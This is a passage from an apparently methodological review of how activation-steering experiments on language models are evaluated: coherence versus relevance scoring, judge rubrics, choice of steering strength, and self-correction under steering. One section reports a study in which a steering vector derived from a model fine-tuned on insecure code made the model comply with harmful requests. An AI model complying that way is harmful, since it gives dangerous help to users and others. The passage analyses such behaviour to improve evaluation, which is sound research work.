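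Bas and Novak conclude that steered models frequently abandon the user's task for the steered behaviour. That may be true, but the averages don't show how many individual answers were both fluent and off-topic. Suppose that fluent answers score 88 for coherence and all others 0, and that relevant answers score 78.6 for relevance and all others 0. Both mixtures below then give a mean coherence of 49.3 and a mean relevance of 44.0.

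| Kind of answer | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent and relevant | 56% | 12% |
| Fluent but off-topic | 0% | 44% |
| Garbled but relevant | 0% | 44% |
| Garbled and off-topic | 44% | 0% |

The real mixture is probably closer to A, because strong steering often makes text incoherent, and incoherent answers are rarely relevant. But even a modest share of fluent, off-topic answers would matter to an evaluator, and these averages can't show whether that share exists. Counting the answers with high coherence and low relevance would show how common they are.

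The averages also combine failures with some successes. Hallucination is one of the 50 behaviours, and successful steering towards it should lower relevance because the rubric penalises made-up content. The averages may also depend heavily on which steering strengths they include. Bas and Novak say they cover all trials, and a set of trials that runs up to strength 20 would include many broken answers that a careful user would avoid.

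In Bas and Novak's tests, steering worked worst for public figures such as Marie Curie. Their mean trait score, which measures how well the response shows the target, was 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with prompting on the same model. Text quality also began to fall at low steering strengths. Personas such as pirates scored 67.1 with steering and 88.7 with prompting, but personality traits scored slightly higher with steering (90.8) than with prompting (87.9). Prompting a model to be Marie Curie can bring up information about her from the model, and Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector changes the manner of a response without bringing up that information.

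Bas and Novak didn't test this explanation separately. Public figures differ from personality traits in more than the knowledge they require, and Bas and Novak acknowledge that a layer other than 15 might suit public figures better. A poor trait score also doesn't mean the answer is off-topic, since a reply could answer the question well without sounding like Marie Curie.

Bas and Novak also varied the number of training examples. For a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples could be used at higher strengths before output quality collapsed. Averaging over more texts reduces accidental differences between the two sides, but it wouldn't remove a topic that runs through the whole set, as the planted topic did.

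### Recovery under steering

A steered model can sometimes return to the question while the steering continues, as Llama-3.3-70B did in the probability example. McKenzie and colleagues used only features that were unrelated to the prompt and had fairly concrete labels, since a response about Hawaiian tourism is easier to recognise as off-topic than one that is slightly too diplomatic. They added the chosen feature's direction to the activations at every generated token, and adjusted the strength for each feature until the model's first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. They also penalised repeated tokens, which reduced looping and probably left more responses readable.

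The judge counted a new attempt only when the response included explicit language such as "Wait, that's not right", and it scored each attempt separately. Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and it improved in about half of those (3.8% of the total). The five models made no second attempts in 7,892 unsteered trials, so steering caused the restarts.

Most derailed answers contained no restart. First attempts by Llama-3.3-70B scored 26.3 on average, compared with about 91 for unsteered answers. If every first attempt scored either 91 (fully on topic) or 0 (completely derailed), about 71% would have been derailed. On that rough assumption, about one derailed answer in ten contained a restart, and about one in twenty improved. Searching for phrases such as "let me try again" would therefore miss most of the failures. The count of restarts also omits any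 response that returned to the question without announcing it.

To look for internal signs of drift, McKenzie and colleagues took the model's unsteered answers to 38 prompts and shuffled them so that each prompt had an answer to a different question. They then searched for features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. Both sets contain the same fluent answers, so they differ only in whether the answer fits the prompt. The search found 26 features. Setting these to zero during steering lowered the share of responses with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, a 25% reduction. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not produce a similar drop.

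This is reasonable evidence that the 26 features contribute to restarts, but they don't cleanly detect off-topic text. Only about half are more active in off-topic text, and the others show little difference or the opposite pattern. McKenzie and colleagues therefore call the 26 features "self-correction-associated". They repeated the test on 20 new prompts, where removing all 26 reduced the rate of successful recovery from 5.0% to 3.8%. With about 240 responses in each condition, that is 12 recoveries versus 9, a difference too small to add much support.

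The features were also 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of self-correcting responses as in responses that were correct from the start. It would be more informative to compare self-correcting responses with those that went off topic and never recovered. If the features were just as active in the latter, they would respond to drift without reliably leading to a correction. If they were inactive there, they might be more closely tied to the restart. An evaluator who wanted to use the features to detect off-topic answers would also need to know how often they are active in good answers, and nobody has tested them for that purpose.

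Reading off-topic words can be enough to make a model restart, even if it doesn't detect the steering vector. In the experiment with supplied openings, the unsteered model restarted more often than the steered model, which had a restart rate of 2% to 3% on the same prompts. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. Continued steering therefore seems to have made successful correction harder.

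What happens after the restart is less clear. When the steered model recovered by itself, the text that followed averaged 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening. Recent on-topic words therefore account for roughly half of the improvement over the 8.7 it scored when it wrote from the beginning. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may be a more effective context than a generic opening, or that correcting itself may engage other internal processes. Selection could also explain part of the gap. They count a recovery only if the later attempt scores higher than the first, so the 54.5 would come from successful attempts, while the 30.4 includes failures.

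Prompting can make restarts more common. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off-topic, 31.7% of its responses contained more than one attempt and 14.8% recovered. After they trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on made-up examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. A phrase such as "Wait, that's not right" is therefore poor evidence that the response returns to the question.

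## What does an evaluation miss if it checks only coherence?

An evaluation that checks only coherence can miss a well-written reply to the wrong question. A score computed from the response alone doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can't measure whether the reply answers it. If the judge also reads the prompt, whether the evaluation catches the failure depends on the rubric and on how the evaluator averages the scores. Researchers use coherence scores to choose the steering strength and to decide which answers to count, so a missed failure can affect both the strength they choose and the success rate they report.

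### The prompt-swap argument

Take the reply "Lower the egg into boiling water, leave it for ten minutes, then cool it." It answers "How do I boil an egg?" but not "How do I change a bicycle tyre?" The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A score computed from the response alone stays the same when the prompt changes.
2. A good answer to one prompt can be attached to another prompt that it does not answer.
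3. The matching pair and the mismatched pair therefore get the same score.
4. So no cut-off on that score can accept the matching pair and reject the mismatched one.

The evaluator accepts a response y to a prompt x if f(y) ≥ t, where f is the coherence score and t is the cut-off. The prompt x doesn't appear in this rule. Suppose the evaluator judges n good answers, each paired once with its own prompt and once with another answer's, for 2n pairs in total. If k of the answers reach the cut-off, the evaluator correctly accepts k matching pairs and correctly rejects n − k mismatched ones. That makes n correct decisions out of 2n, or 50%, which is no better than chance, whatever the cut-off.

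Repetition counts, perplexity computed without the prompt, and the fluency rating in AxBench can't show whether a response addresses the prompt, because none of them takes the prompt into account. A careful human who reads only the response has the same problem. A more capable judge wouldn't help unless it was also given the prompt.

However, the argument doesn't show how often steered models fail in this way, because a test set in which half the answers belong to other prompts is artificial. If steered models went off topic only when their text was also broken, a response-only score would catch the failures anyway. Coherence scores may do better in practice than the argument suggests, since many judges see the prompt and strong steering often damages coherence and relevance together.

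### When the judge sees the prompt

The first premise is false for a judge whose score depends on the prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) use the *Persona Vectors* rubric, which scores how coherent the answer is "in the context of the question". In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) also include relevance to the question in their judge's criteria. Either judge should mark down the egg recipe when the question is about a bicycle tyre.

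A judge that sees the prompt may still give it little weight in the score. An evaluator can measure the prompt's effect by pairing answers with the wrong prompts and scoring them again. McKenzie and colleagues shuffled unsteered answers among prompts in this way to find features that respond to a mismatch. If answers average 95 with their own prompts and 90 after shuffling, the judge is mostly scoring the prose. If the average falls to 10, the judge is probably good at detecting off-topic answers, at least when they are about a completely different subject.

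That test is much less informative about answers that are on topic but unresponsive, because a shuffled answer is usually off topic. The rubrics also do little to catch unresponsive answers that stay on topic. Heyman and Vandeputte's judge may give full marks to a completely incorrect answer, and Cao and colleagues note that a clear refusal can score highly.

### When coherence and relevance fall together

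Checking only coherence would be enough if coherence and relevance always fell together. At high steering strengths they often do, as Bas and Novak's averages suggest. Cao and colleagues' examples of degraded output at the two highest strengths they tested consist of repeated or stray formatting markers. A coherence check rejects such text, so its relevance doesn't need a separate check.

Coherence and responsiveness are less closely linked at intermediate steering strengths. The Roman Empire answer from Oozeer and colleagues is an example. At the same steering step, the model still wrote a readable argument about free speech when asked about free speech, but when asked whether companies should disclose their carbon footprints, it repeated "The case of the British monarch". This repetition would probably lower average coherence at that step, giving a researcher a reason to steer less. But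 the lower average wouldn't identify the Roman Empire answer as a failure, and filtering out individual incoherent answers might not remove it.

A correlation between coherence and relevance measured across all steering strengths can therefore be misleading. Much of it may come from comparing good answers at low strengths with gibberish at high ones. Researchers usually discard the settings that produce gibberish, and among the remaining settings, coherence varies too little to predict relevance well.

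### Choosing the steering strength

Oozeer and colleagues choose the steering strength with a binary search. They start with a wide range, typically 0.1 to 1,024, and use GPT-4o-mini to score the coherence of text steered at a strength within it. If the score is above a threshold, they continue in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. The search is quick because 12 rounds narrow the range to a width of about 0.25. They then keep the largest strength that scored above the threshold. They repeat the search for every combination of target styles.

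They reason that the steering strength α should be as large as possible without harming coherence, so that the target behaviour is easy to see. This works well if coherence fails first. But if the model stops answering the question at a lower strength, the search can continue past that point if their judge accepts fluent digressions as coherent. After the search, they use a classifier to choose the layer. It measures how strongly the target style appears in the model's final-layer activations, so it doesn't directly test whether the answer addresses the question either.

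Heyman and Vandeputte use a similar search to compare steering methods fairly. A method can often look better because the researcher has steered harder, so they compare how strongly each method brings out a trait when its answers average 80 out of 100 for coherence. For each trait, they sample ten answers to each of 20 questions at every strength they try, or 200 answers per strength. The search starts with strengths between 0 and 10 and tests the midpoint. If average coherence is above 80, it moves to higher strengths, and otherwise to lower ones.

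The search rarely lands on exactly 80, so they interpolate between the nearest results on either side. For coherence levels C₁ < 80 < C₂, with trait scores T₁ and T₂, the estimate is

T(80) = T₁ + (T₂ − T₁) × (80 − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

If the trait score is 96 at a coherence of 78 and 90 at a coherence of 82, the estimate is 93.

The average coherence score can be 80 even when many answers are off topic and the judge penalises them for it. If good answers score 95 and off-topic answers score 0, about 16% of the answers can be off topic before the average falls below 80. If off-topic answers score 50, a third of the answers can be off topic. If unresponsive answers also score 95, every answer can be unresponsive and the average will still be above 80.

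The chosen coherence level also affects which method appears better. With Llama-3.1-8B, one of Heyman and Vandeputte's single-layer methods scored 98.8 for the traits at a coherence of 80, compared with 95.7 for prompting. When they held the method to the same average coherence as prompting, its trait score fell to 74.7. Neither comparison includes a separate score for whether the answers did what the user asked.

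Their results on AxBench, where a judge rates relevance separately, suggest that this omission could matter. On the concepts for Gemma-2-2B, their best method scored 0.871 out of 2, compared with 0.731 for prompting, because it expressed the concepts more strongly. Answer relevance dropped noticeably, so a method can score higher overall while its answers become less relevant. The trait experiments used different models and targets, so this doesn't establish a similar drop there.

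Herbster and colleagues set the minimum coherence score at 90% of the model's score under a benign system prompt without steering, so a model that scores 95 there must score at least 85.5 when steered. Within that limit, they choose the layer, strength and token positions that bring out the trait most. This minimum still limits only the loss of coherence, and whether the prompt-swap argument applies depends on which of their two definitions of coherence the judge follows.

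Choosing a steering strength by coherence alone can go wrong. Suppose an evaluator steers a model towards fishing and asks it the same 100 practical questions at each of four strengths. A judge given only the responses scores fluent text 90 and broken text 10.

| Strength α | Answers the question, mentions fishing | Answers the question, no fishing | Fluent text about fishing, no answer | Broken text | Mean coherence |
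|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 70 | 2 | 0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 60 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 88.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4 | 55 | 10 | 82.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 60 | 42.0 |

If evaluators pick the largest steering strength with a mean coherence of at least 80, they choose α = 6, where the model answers only 35 of the 100 questions. If they also require the model to answer at least 80 questions, they choose α = 4, where it answers 86. At α = 4, the model also produces nearly twice as many answers that include fishing, 60 instead of 31.

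Showing the judge the questions could fix this example. If the judge gives 40 to fluent text that doesn't answer, mean coherence at α = 6 falls to 54.5, while α = 4 still passes with 82.4, so the evaluator makes the better choice without a separate responsiveness score. For α = 6 to pass, those 55 replies would have to average at least 86. That would be surprising if they were all about trout, but much less so if they resembled "Anglers have long packed boiled eggs for a day on the river", which stays close to the question without answering it.

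### Counting a behaviour after a coherence filter

Researchers also use coherence as a filter before counting how often a behaviour appears. This is reasonable, since a broken sentence that happens to contain "trout" shouldn't count as successful steering. But a fluent reply about trout that doesn't answer the question about eggs can pass both tests, because it reads well and mentions the target concept.

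In the constructed example, an evaluator who counts every fluent reply that mentions fishing would record 86 successes at α = 6, although 55 of those replies don't answer the question. The count at α = 4 is only 72, so stronger steering would appear to work better. The same problem can arise when steering targets a trait. "What a wonderful question, you clearly have excellent taste in breakfast" is fluent and flattering, so it could count as successful steering towards flattery even if the user isn't told how to boil the egg.

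In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, the coherence filter removes most of the answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then built a steering vector from the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompts. They added this vector to the original model and gave it 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Their main measure is the number of responses that are both harmful and above 50 for coherence, divided by all 313 prompts.

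The table gives their results at three steering strengths. The last column, calculated from their counts, instead divides by the number of responses that passed the filter.

| Strength α | Passed the coherence filter | Passed and harmful | Share of all 313 | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 12.8% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The 12.8% and the 63.5% describe the same 40 responses. The first is the chance that a prompt produces a coherent, harmful response, and the second is how often a response is harmful once it has passed the filter. They are related by

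P(coherent and harmful) = P(coherent) × P(harmful given coherent)

which at α = 3 gives 0.201 × 0.635 = 0.128. The first factor can fall while the second rises, so a lower overall rate doesn't necessarily mean that the readable responses are safer. Cao and colleagues make a similar point when they warn against treating the decline at high strengths as a return to safe behaviour.

The choice of denominator could change which strength looks most dangerous. The share of all prompts that produced coherent and harmful responses peaked at α = 2.5, with 117 responses (37.4%). If 185 or more responses passed the filter at that strength, the harmful rate among passing responses would be below the 63.5% at α = 3, and α = 3 would look more dangerous.

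Dividing by all 313 prompts at least uses the same prompts at every strength. If a researcher divides by the responses that passed, comparing α = 1 with α = 3 means comparing all 313 prompts with the 63 whose answers stayed coherent at α = 3. Those 63 are unlikely to be a random fifth, because steering affects some prompts more than others. They might, for instance, be mostly requests on subjects close to the vector's. To separate the effect of steering from that of this selection, the researcher could report the unsteered model's results on the same 63 prompts.

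The pass rate also helps to interpret a result of zero. When Cao and colleagues steered a model with a vector made from a model fine-tuned on secure code, it gave no harmful responses and all 313 passed the filter, so it stayed coherent without giving harmful help. With the insecure-code vector at α = 5, the model also gave no coherent, harmful responses, but only four responses passed, so this zero mostly shows that the model had stopped producing usable text.

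Off-topic responses could in principle add to the harmful count. On StrongREJECT, a judge records whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how convincing (c) and how specific (u) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

S = (1 − r)(c + u − 2) / 8

and any score above 0 counts as harmful. A fluent digression is not a refusal, so a rating of 2 for either quality would be enough if the digression also passed the coherence filter. On a second benchmark, HEx-PHI, a response counts only if it gets the maximum harm rating of 5, which a digression is much less likely to receive.

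For all six steered models, the rates on StrongREJECT were lower than those on HEx-PHI. In the main comparison, for example, Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 23.3% on StrongREJECT and 35.3% on HEx-PHI. If digressions had greatly inflated the first count, the StrongREJECT rates would probably have been higher than the HEx-PHI rates. The comparison gives no sign that digressions drove the results, but it is only weak evidence because the two benchmarks use different requests and generation settings.

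Cao and colleagues also use a separate judge to score how much unrequested programming material a response contains, from 0 for none to 100 when code or talk of code almost entirely replaces what the user asked for. Among the responses counted as harmful on StrongREJECT, the average score was 40.3 for the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B and 11.4 for the steered one. A response can therefore pass a coherence filter that considers relevance and still contain a lot of unrequested material. The averages don't show in how many responses code completely replaced the answer, since moderate amounts of code in every response could produce the same average as a few responses that were entirely code.

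## Can relevance scores find off-topic answers?

A relevance score should catch a reply about trout when the question was how to boil an egg, as long as the evaluator keeps it separate from the other scores. It is less likely to catch a reply about eggs that never explains how to boil one, because the AxBench rubric, which later papers reuse or adapt, covers only the topic. Stricter rubrics and automatic measures can catch some of those replies, but each has gaps, and researchers have done little to test them on steered text.

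### How AxBench scores relevance

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering methods on many more concepts than earlier tests used. They steered two of Google's instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, they sampled 500 concepts from public lists of labels for sparse-autoencoder features. A typical label is "references to rental services and associated equipment".

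For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a set of test requests for chat models. The steered model wrote a reply of up to 128 tokens to each instruction at each of 14 strengths, which gave 140 replies per concept, or 70,000 for one method at one layer. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for the concept and the other five to test the method at that strength.

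GPT-4o-mini scored every reply 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relation to the instruction, and fluency. Each score had its own prompt, and the model wrote a short explanation before giving the number. Wu and colleagues had also tried a single combined prompt, but with it the model usually overlooked a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction.

Prompting the model to include the concept had the highest average overall score, 0.894 out of 2. The best steering method was Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1, which learns its direction from training examples. It averaged 0.543, compared with 0.239 for difference in means and 0.165 for sparse-autoencoder features.

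The instruction score fell steadily for every method as the strength rose. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but kept rising more or less throughout at the later ones. A rising concept score and a falling instruction score would be expected if the concept were crowding out the answer. But broken text full of concept words could produce the same pattern, because Wu and colleagues tell the concept judge to disregard grammar and logic. Counting the replies that got 2 for fluency and 0 for the instruction would separate the two explanations. AxBench collects the ratings needed for that count, but the published results are averages.

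### What a topic-only rubric misses

Wu and colleagues sometimes call the instruction score "instruction-following" and take its decline as a sign that strong steering harms capabilities. But the score is narrower than instruction-following, because the judge's prompt tells it to "Focus solely on the degree of relatedness in terms of topic" and to ignore coherence and informativeness.

Of the five outcomes in the egg example, only the trout reply clearly deserves a 0. A recipe with the wrong cooking time is about boiling eggs, so it should get a 2, the same as a correct one. Broken text with "egg" and "boil" in it might get a 1, though its fluency score would be low. The remark about anglers who pack boiled eggs is fluent, mentions fishing, and is about boiled eggs, so it could get full marks on all three scores without telling the user how to boil one.

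One practical reason to judge only the topic is that replies stop at 128 tokens, so a good recipe with a long introduction might be cut off before the step where the egg goes into the water. A judge who demanded a complete answer would penalise replies for the length limit as well as for the effects of steering.

A relevance score of 1 is a useful warning, but an evaluator can't determine from it whether the model was answering the question. Wu and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B to explain natural selection while steering it towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". Under one method, the model wrote "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and reviewed it as an event, crediting the enthusiasm of everyone involved. Under ReFT-r1, it described a meadow of creatures with different traits, which may have been leading up to an explanation when the text reached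 the length limit. The judge gave both replies 2 for fluency and 1 for relevance to the instruction.

Another sample's heading describes it as fluent but irrelevant. The text is about picnics, laughter and gentle breezes and doesn't mention natural selection, yet the printed scores are 2 for the instruction and 0 for the concept. Those two scores are the wrong way round, and all three printed scores match those of the previous sample, so this is probably a copying error. If it isn't, the judge missed the kind of failure that the instruction score is meant to detect.

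The prompting baseline's score of 0.894 isn't good evidence that prompted models did what the user asked. GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts from a template that told it to make responses mention the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question". The baseline therefore allowed unresponsive answers, which would have lost few marks under a topic-only rubric. The one prompted reply in the samples does explain natural selection, so there is no sign that such answers were common.

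Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute AxBench's ranking of methods. They suspected that sparse-autoencoder features had done badly partly because they were poorly labelled. To relabel the features, they took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched each feature with the tags that users had put on the posts that activated it. They kept the best matches. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, a fine-tuning method, but below prompting.

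The LoRA figure isn't directly comparable, because it comes from the original AxBench concepts. The new labels may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases where the judge gave a concept score of 0 to text about the label or something very close to it. Their result is a good reason to doubt AxBench's conclusion about sparse autoencoders. It has less bearing on relevance, because they kept the benchmark's scoring and didn't examine the instruction score separately.

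### Stricter rubrics

Xenos and colleagues keep the AxBench rubric for topical concepts but use a stricter one of their own for personality traits and emotions. Their judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rates "prompt adherence" from 0 to 100 based on whether the text has the right format, topic and intent. A text that ignores the task gets 0, one that is loosely related but drifts gets 50, and one that fully addresses the task gets 100. Including intent gives the judge a reason to mark down the remark about anglers.

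The judge is also instructed not to count the target trait as drift. If a researcher steers towards joy and asks for a story about grocery shopping, a very joyful story about grocery shopping is still fully on task. This avoids a problem with McKenzie and colleagues' rubric, which would penalise a mention of a fishing rod even when the researcher wanted one.

It is less clear how well the rule would work when the target is a topic. Any scene can be joyful, but writing about fishing takes up space in a reply that should be about eggs. The trout reply expresses the target, which the rule excuses, but it also abandons the question, which the rubric penalises. A careful judge should still give it a low score, but Xenos and colleagues didn't test this rubric on topics. Their 55 emotion prompts were also easy to satisfy, because they were short writing tasks like the grocery story, and a model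 can complete most such tasks in many ways.

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steer models towards other languages, compliance with harmful requests, and brevity. Their judge, Qwen3-8B, gives each reply one score for "output relevance": 0 if it is unrelated or gibberish, 1 if it is incomplete, partly off-target or minimally useful, and 2 if it is relevant, coherent and meaningful.

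The middle band suits the remark about anglers. However, Kang and colleagues limit replies to 64 tokens whenever they aren't steering towards brevity, so a good recipe cut off by the limit might be scored there too. The lowest band combines relevance with coherence. The trout reply and a string of repeated words both get 0, so an evaluator who sees only the zeros can't tell whether the steering changed the subject or made the writing incoherent.

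Kang and colleagues also tell the judge to disregard whether a reply refuses. That makes sense for harmful requests, where they measure compliance separately, but it leaves a gap when they steer towards brevity. They score brevity as

1 − min(L_steered / L_baseline, 1)

where the two lengths are in tokens. Suppose the unsteered model answers the egg question in 200 tokens and the steered model says "I'm sorry, but I can't help with cooking" in 10. The brevity score is 0.95. If the judge gives the refusal a 2, which becomes 1 when they rescale it, the combined score (a harmonic mean) is 0.97. A model that refused everything would look almost perfect.

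The brief replies that Kang and colleagues print are real attempts to answer, but one of them falls short. Llama-3.1-8B, steered towards both German and brevity, was asked how vaccinations protect individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is. It replied that vaccines protect against infections and that no infection means no illness and no pain. Kang and colleagues list this reply among their successes, although it never mentions herd immunity.

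The table shows how each rubric should treat the egg replies. These are expectations from the wording of the rubrics, not measured scores.

| Reply to "How do I boil an egg?" | Wu and colleagues, instruction (0–2) | Xenos and colleagues, adherence (0–100) | Kang and colleagues, relevance (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken text containing "egg" and "boil" | 0 or 1 | Low | 0 |
| Trout feed best in the early morning | 0 | Near 0 | 0 |
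| Anglers have long packed boiled eggs | 1 or 2 | About 50 | 1 |
| Needless refusal to help with cooking | 1 | Low, though the rubric doesn't cover refusals | Possibly 2 |
| Recipe with the wrong cooking time | 2 | Near 100 | 2 |
| Correct recipe that mentions a fishing rod | 2 | Near 100 | 2 |

None of the three rubrics would catch the wrong cooking time, which is reasonable, because correctness is a separate question from relevance.

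### Measures that don't ask a judge for a score

The simplest automatic measure is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response. It can score the remark about anglers too high and the bare answer "Ten minutes" too low.

Evaluators of retrieval systems, which look up documents and then answer from them, have a less direct method. *Ragas* (2023) describes it. A language model reads only the answer and writes n questions that the answer might be responding to. The evaluator then compares these with the real question q:

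AR = (1/n) Σ cos(E(q), E(qᵢ))

Here qᵢ is the i-th generated question and E(·) gives its embedding. The model would probably turn "Lower the egg into boiling water" into "How do you boil an egg?", which is almost the real question. It might turn the trout reply into "When is the best time to catch trout?" and the remark about anglers into "What food do anglers take to the river?" That last question is further from the real one than the remark itself is. Using generated questions has an advantage over comparing the prompt and the response directly, because they reflect what the response answers as well as what it mentions.

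The method can penalize a good answer when steering succeeds. A correct recipe that mentions rigging a rod might produce the question "How long should an angler boil an egg?", which would lower the score. Short answers are also a problem, since "Ten minutes" could answer thousands of questions. The evaluator then has to decide what counts as a low score. In *ragR* (2026), a version of these measures for the R programming language, the average can range from −1 to 1, and the developers map it onto three levels to compare it with human ratings. Cut-offs chosen for factual questions may not work for story requests.

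Some evidence suggests that trained judges do better. *ARES* (2023) describes a system that trains a separate judge model for answer relevance, and its accuracy averaged 14.4 percentage points higher than Ragas's. The tests used ordinary question-answering data, so the gap could be quite different on steered text.

A third measure uses the unsteered model's own probabilities. The evaluator computes the log-probability of the response y with the prompt x in the context, computes it again without the prompt, and subtracts:

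G = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

Having the prompt in context should make a responsive answer much easier to predict. Suppose a responsive answer has a log-probability of −300 with the prompt and −340 without it, so G, the difference, is 40 nats. An off-topic answer might have −310 with the prompt and −311 without it, so G is 1 nat. The prompt makes the first answer e^40 (more than 10^17) times more likely and the second about 2.7 times more likely.

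The first term, log p(y | x), would hardly separate the two answers on its own. If both are 200 tokens long, their cross-entropies given the prompt are 1.50 and 1.55 nats per token, so their perplexities differ by about 5%. Subtracting log p(y) removes most of the effect of how predictable each answer is as English prose and leaves the part that depends on the prompt. It also makes the score fairer to short answers. "Ten minutes" might have a log-probability of −4 after the egg question and −14 without it, a gain of 10 nats from two words.

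Relevance scores are poor at detecting late changes of subject. If a response opens with two sentences on boiling eggs, those sentences already reveal the topic, so the prompt adds little to the prediction of what follows. Suppose the opening adds 35 nats to G and the rest of the response is about trout. The switch might lower the response's log-probability by 9 nats with the prompt and 8 without it, because trout are unexpected either way, so G falls only to 34. Scoring each sentence without the earlier ones in the context would reveal the switch, but it would also give a low score to an on-topic sentence like "Then cool it", which could belong to almost any recipe.

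G is no better than the AxBench rubric at judging correctness, because a question about eggs makes both "one minute" and "ten minutes" far more likely. The remark about anglers would score somewhere in between, because the prompt makes "boiled eggs" more likely but not the mention of anglers.

The evaluator must also decide what the model sees when the prompt is missing. Chat models expect a user's message, and a blank message may give a different log p(y) from "Tell me something." One solution is to average the probability of the response over m other prompts from the test set:

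G′ = log p(y | x) − log[ (1/m) Σ p(y | x′ⱼ) ]

This compares the real prompt with a typical wrong one, which is closer to what the evaluator wants to know.

### Repeating the prompt

An off-topic reply can repeat the question first: "How do I boil an egg? Many people wonder how to boil an egg. Trout feed best in the early morning." This is no more useful than the original remark about trout, but it should score better on all three automatic measures. Its embedding is closer to the prompt's because it contains the prompt's words, and a model that predicts the question from the reply will probably copy the one in the text.

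Suppose the copied question has a negative log-probability of 22 nats without the prompt and 2 nats with it. Copying the question then raises the log-probability gain G by 20 nats, from 1 to 21, which is about half the good answer's gain. A second copy adds very little because the first is already in the context.

Models often restate a question before answering it, so a steered model could plausibly restate the question, go off topic, and still get a high relevance score. An evaluator can reduce this problem by deleting from the reply, before scoring it, any run of four or more words that also appears in the prompt. A good answer loses little, since its content, such as the method for boiling an egg, remains. This won't remove paraphrases of the question, and a judge that grades only on topic may also give a high score to a reply that repeats the question and then ignores it.

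### Testing a scorer with the wrong prompts

The shuffling test from the previous section can also show whether a relevance scorer works, as long as the evaluator starts with unsteered answers that respond to their prompts. The evaluator can summarize the result as the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair of prompt and answer scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched pair. This probability is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0.5 for one that ignores the prompt.

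Most randomly shuffled pairs are easy to reject. A harder test pairs the egg recipe with "How do I poach an egg?" or "Why do eggs go hard when you boil them?" The recipe is then nearly on topic but doesn't answer the question. The AxBench rubric should do badly on these pairs because its wording gives the judge little reason to reject them, while a rubric that covers intent should do better.

Some test answers should also contain the target concept. If the concept is fishing, the evaluator can ask the unsteered model to mention fishing in its answers, check that they still address their questions, and then shuffle them to create mismatched pairs. If the scorer gives the matching pairs lower scores, it is treating the concept as off-topic. It is giving credit for the concept if it passes a mismatched pair because the question is about rivers.

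A scorer that does well on a test with equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs can still be wrong about most of the replies it flags when off-topic replies are rare. Suppose it accepts 95% of matching pairs and rejects 95% of mismatched ones. In the constructed example from the previous section, 98 of the 100 replies at α = 2 answered the question and 2 were fluent but off-topic. The scorer would flag about 2 off-topic replies and about 5 good ones. At α = 6, with 55 off-topic replies and 35 good ones, it would flag about 52 correctly and 2 by mistake. The scorer is therefore much better at detecting that strong steering has gone wrong than at finding rare failures under mild steering.

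Shuffling steered replies shows how much they depend on their prompts, though the pairs no longer come with correct labels, because a steered reply may not fit its own prompt. The measure is the drop in the average score. If unsteered replies average 92 with their own prompts and 6 with the wrong ones, the drop is 86. If steered replies average 40 and 7, the drop is 33, or 38% as large. Replies about trout add almost nothing to the drop, because they fit every prompt equally badly. "What a wonderful question" also adds nothing, even if the judge scores it highly.

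No one seems to have published a wrong-prompt test of a relevance scorer on steered text. McKenzie and colleagues used their shuffled answers to search for features inside the model, not to check their judge. *Where Steering Signals Come From* reports high agreement between its judge and independent labels on a sample of steered outputs, but those labels cover whether the target appeared and whether the text was readable, not relevance. Xenos and colleagues came closest to a direct check. They had people rate steered replies for relevance and found moderate agreement with their judge. The study used the topic-only rubric, so their stricter rubric remains untested against human ratings.

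## Do human raters and automated judges notice unresponsive answers?

People and LLM judges usually notice when an answer is about the wrong subject, as long as they see the prompt and are asked whether the answer fits it. There is much less evidence on whether they notice when an answer stays on the subject but doesn't do what the prompt asked. In the most detailed human study of steered text, raters were told to ignore that distinction. Researchers have tested whether LLM judges notice it, but on unsteered text.

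### A study with 23 raters

To check their LLM judge against people, Xenos and colleagues chose ten AxBench concepts, including fishing, dog training and islands, and paired each with six instructions. They left out punctuation because text steered towards it can look like broken text. For each of the 60 instructions, they collected one unsteered response and four steered ones. The steering methods were difference in means, their own projection method, Linear-AcT, and PCA, which steers along the directions in which the concept's activations vary most. The judge failed to score four of the 300 responses, which left 296. They ran each method at its best settings, so the sample probably contains less broken text than a sweep over all strengths would.

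Each of the 23 raters scored 17 or 18 responses in about half an hour. They didn't know which method had produced a response, and nobody saw two responses to the same instruction. Raters gave each response a score from 0 to 2 on three successive screens:

1. The first showed the response alone and asked how well written it was.
2. The second added the instruction and asked how closely the response was related to it.
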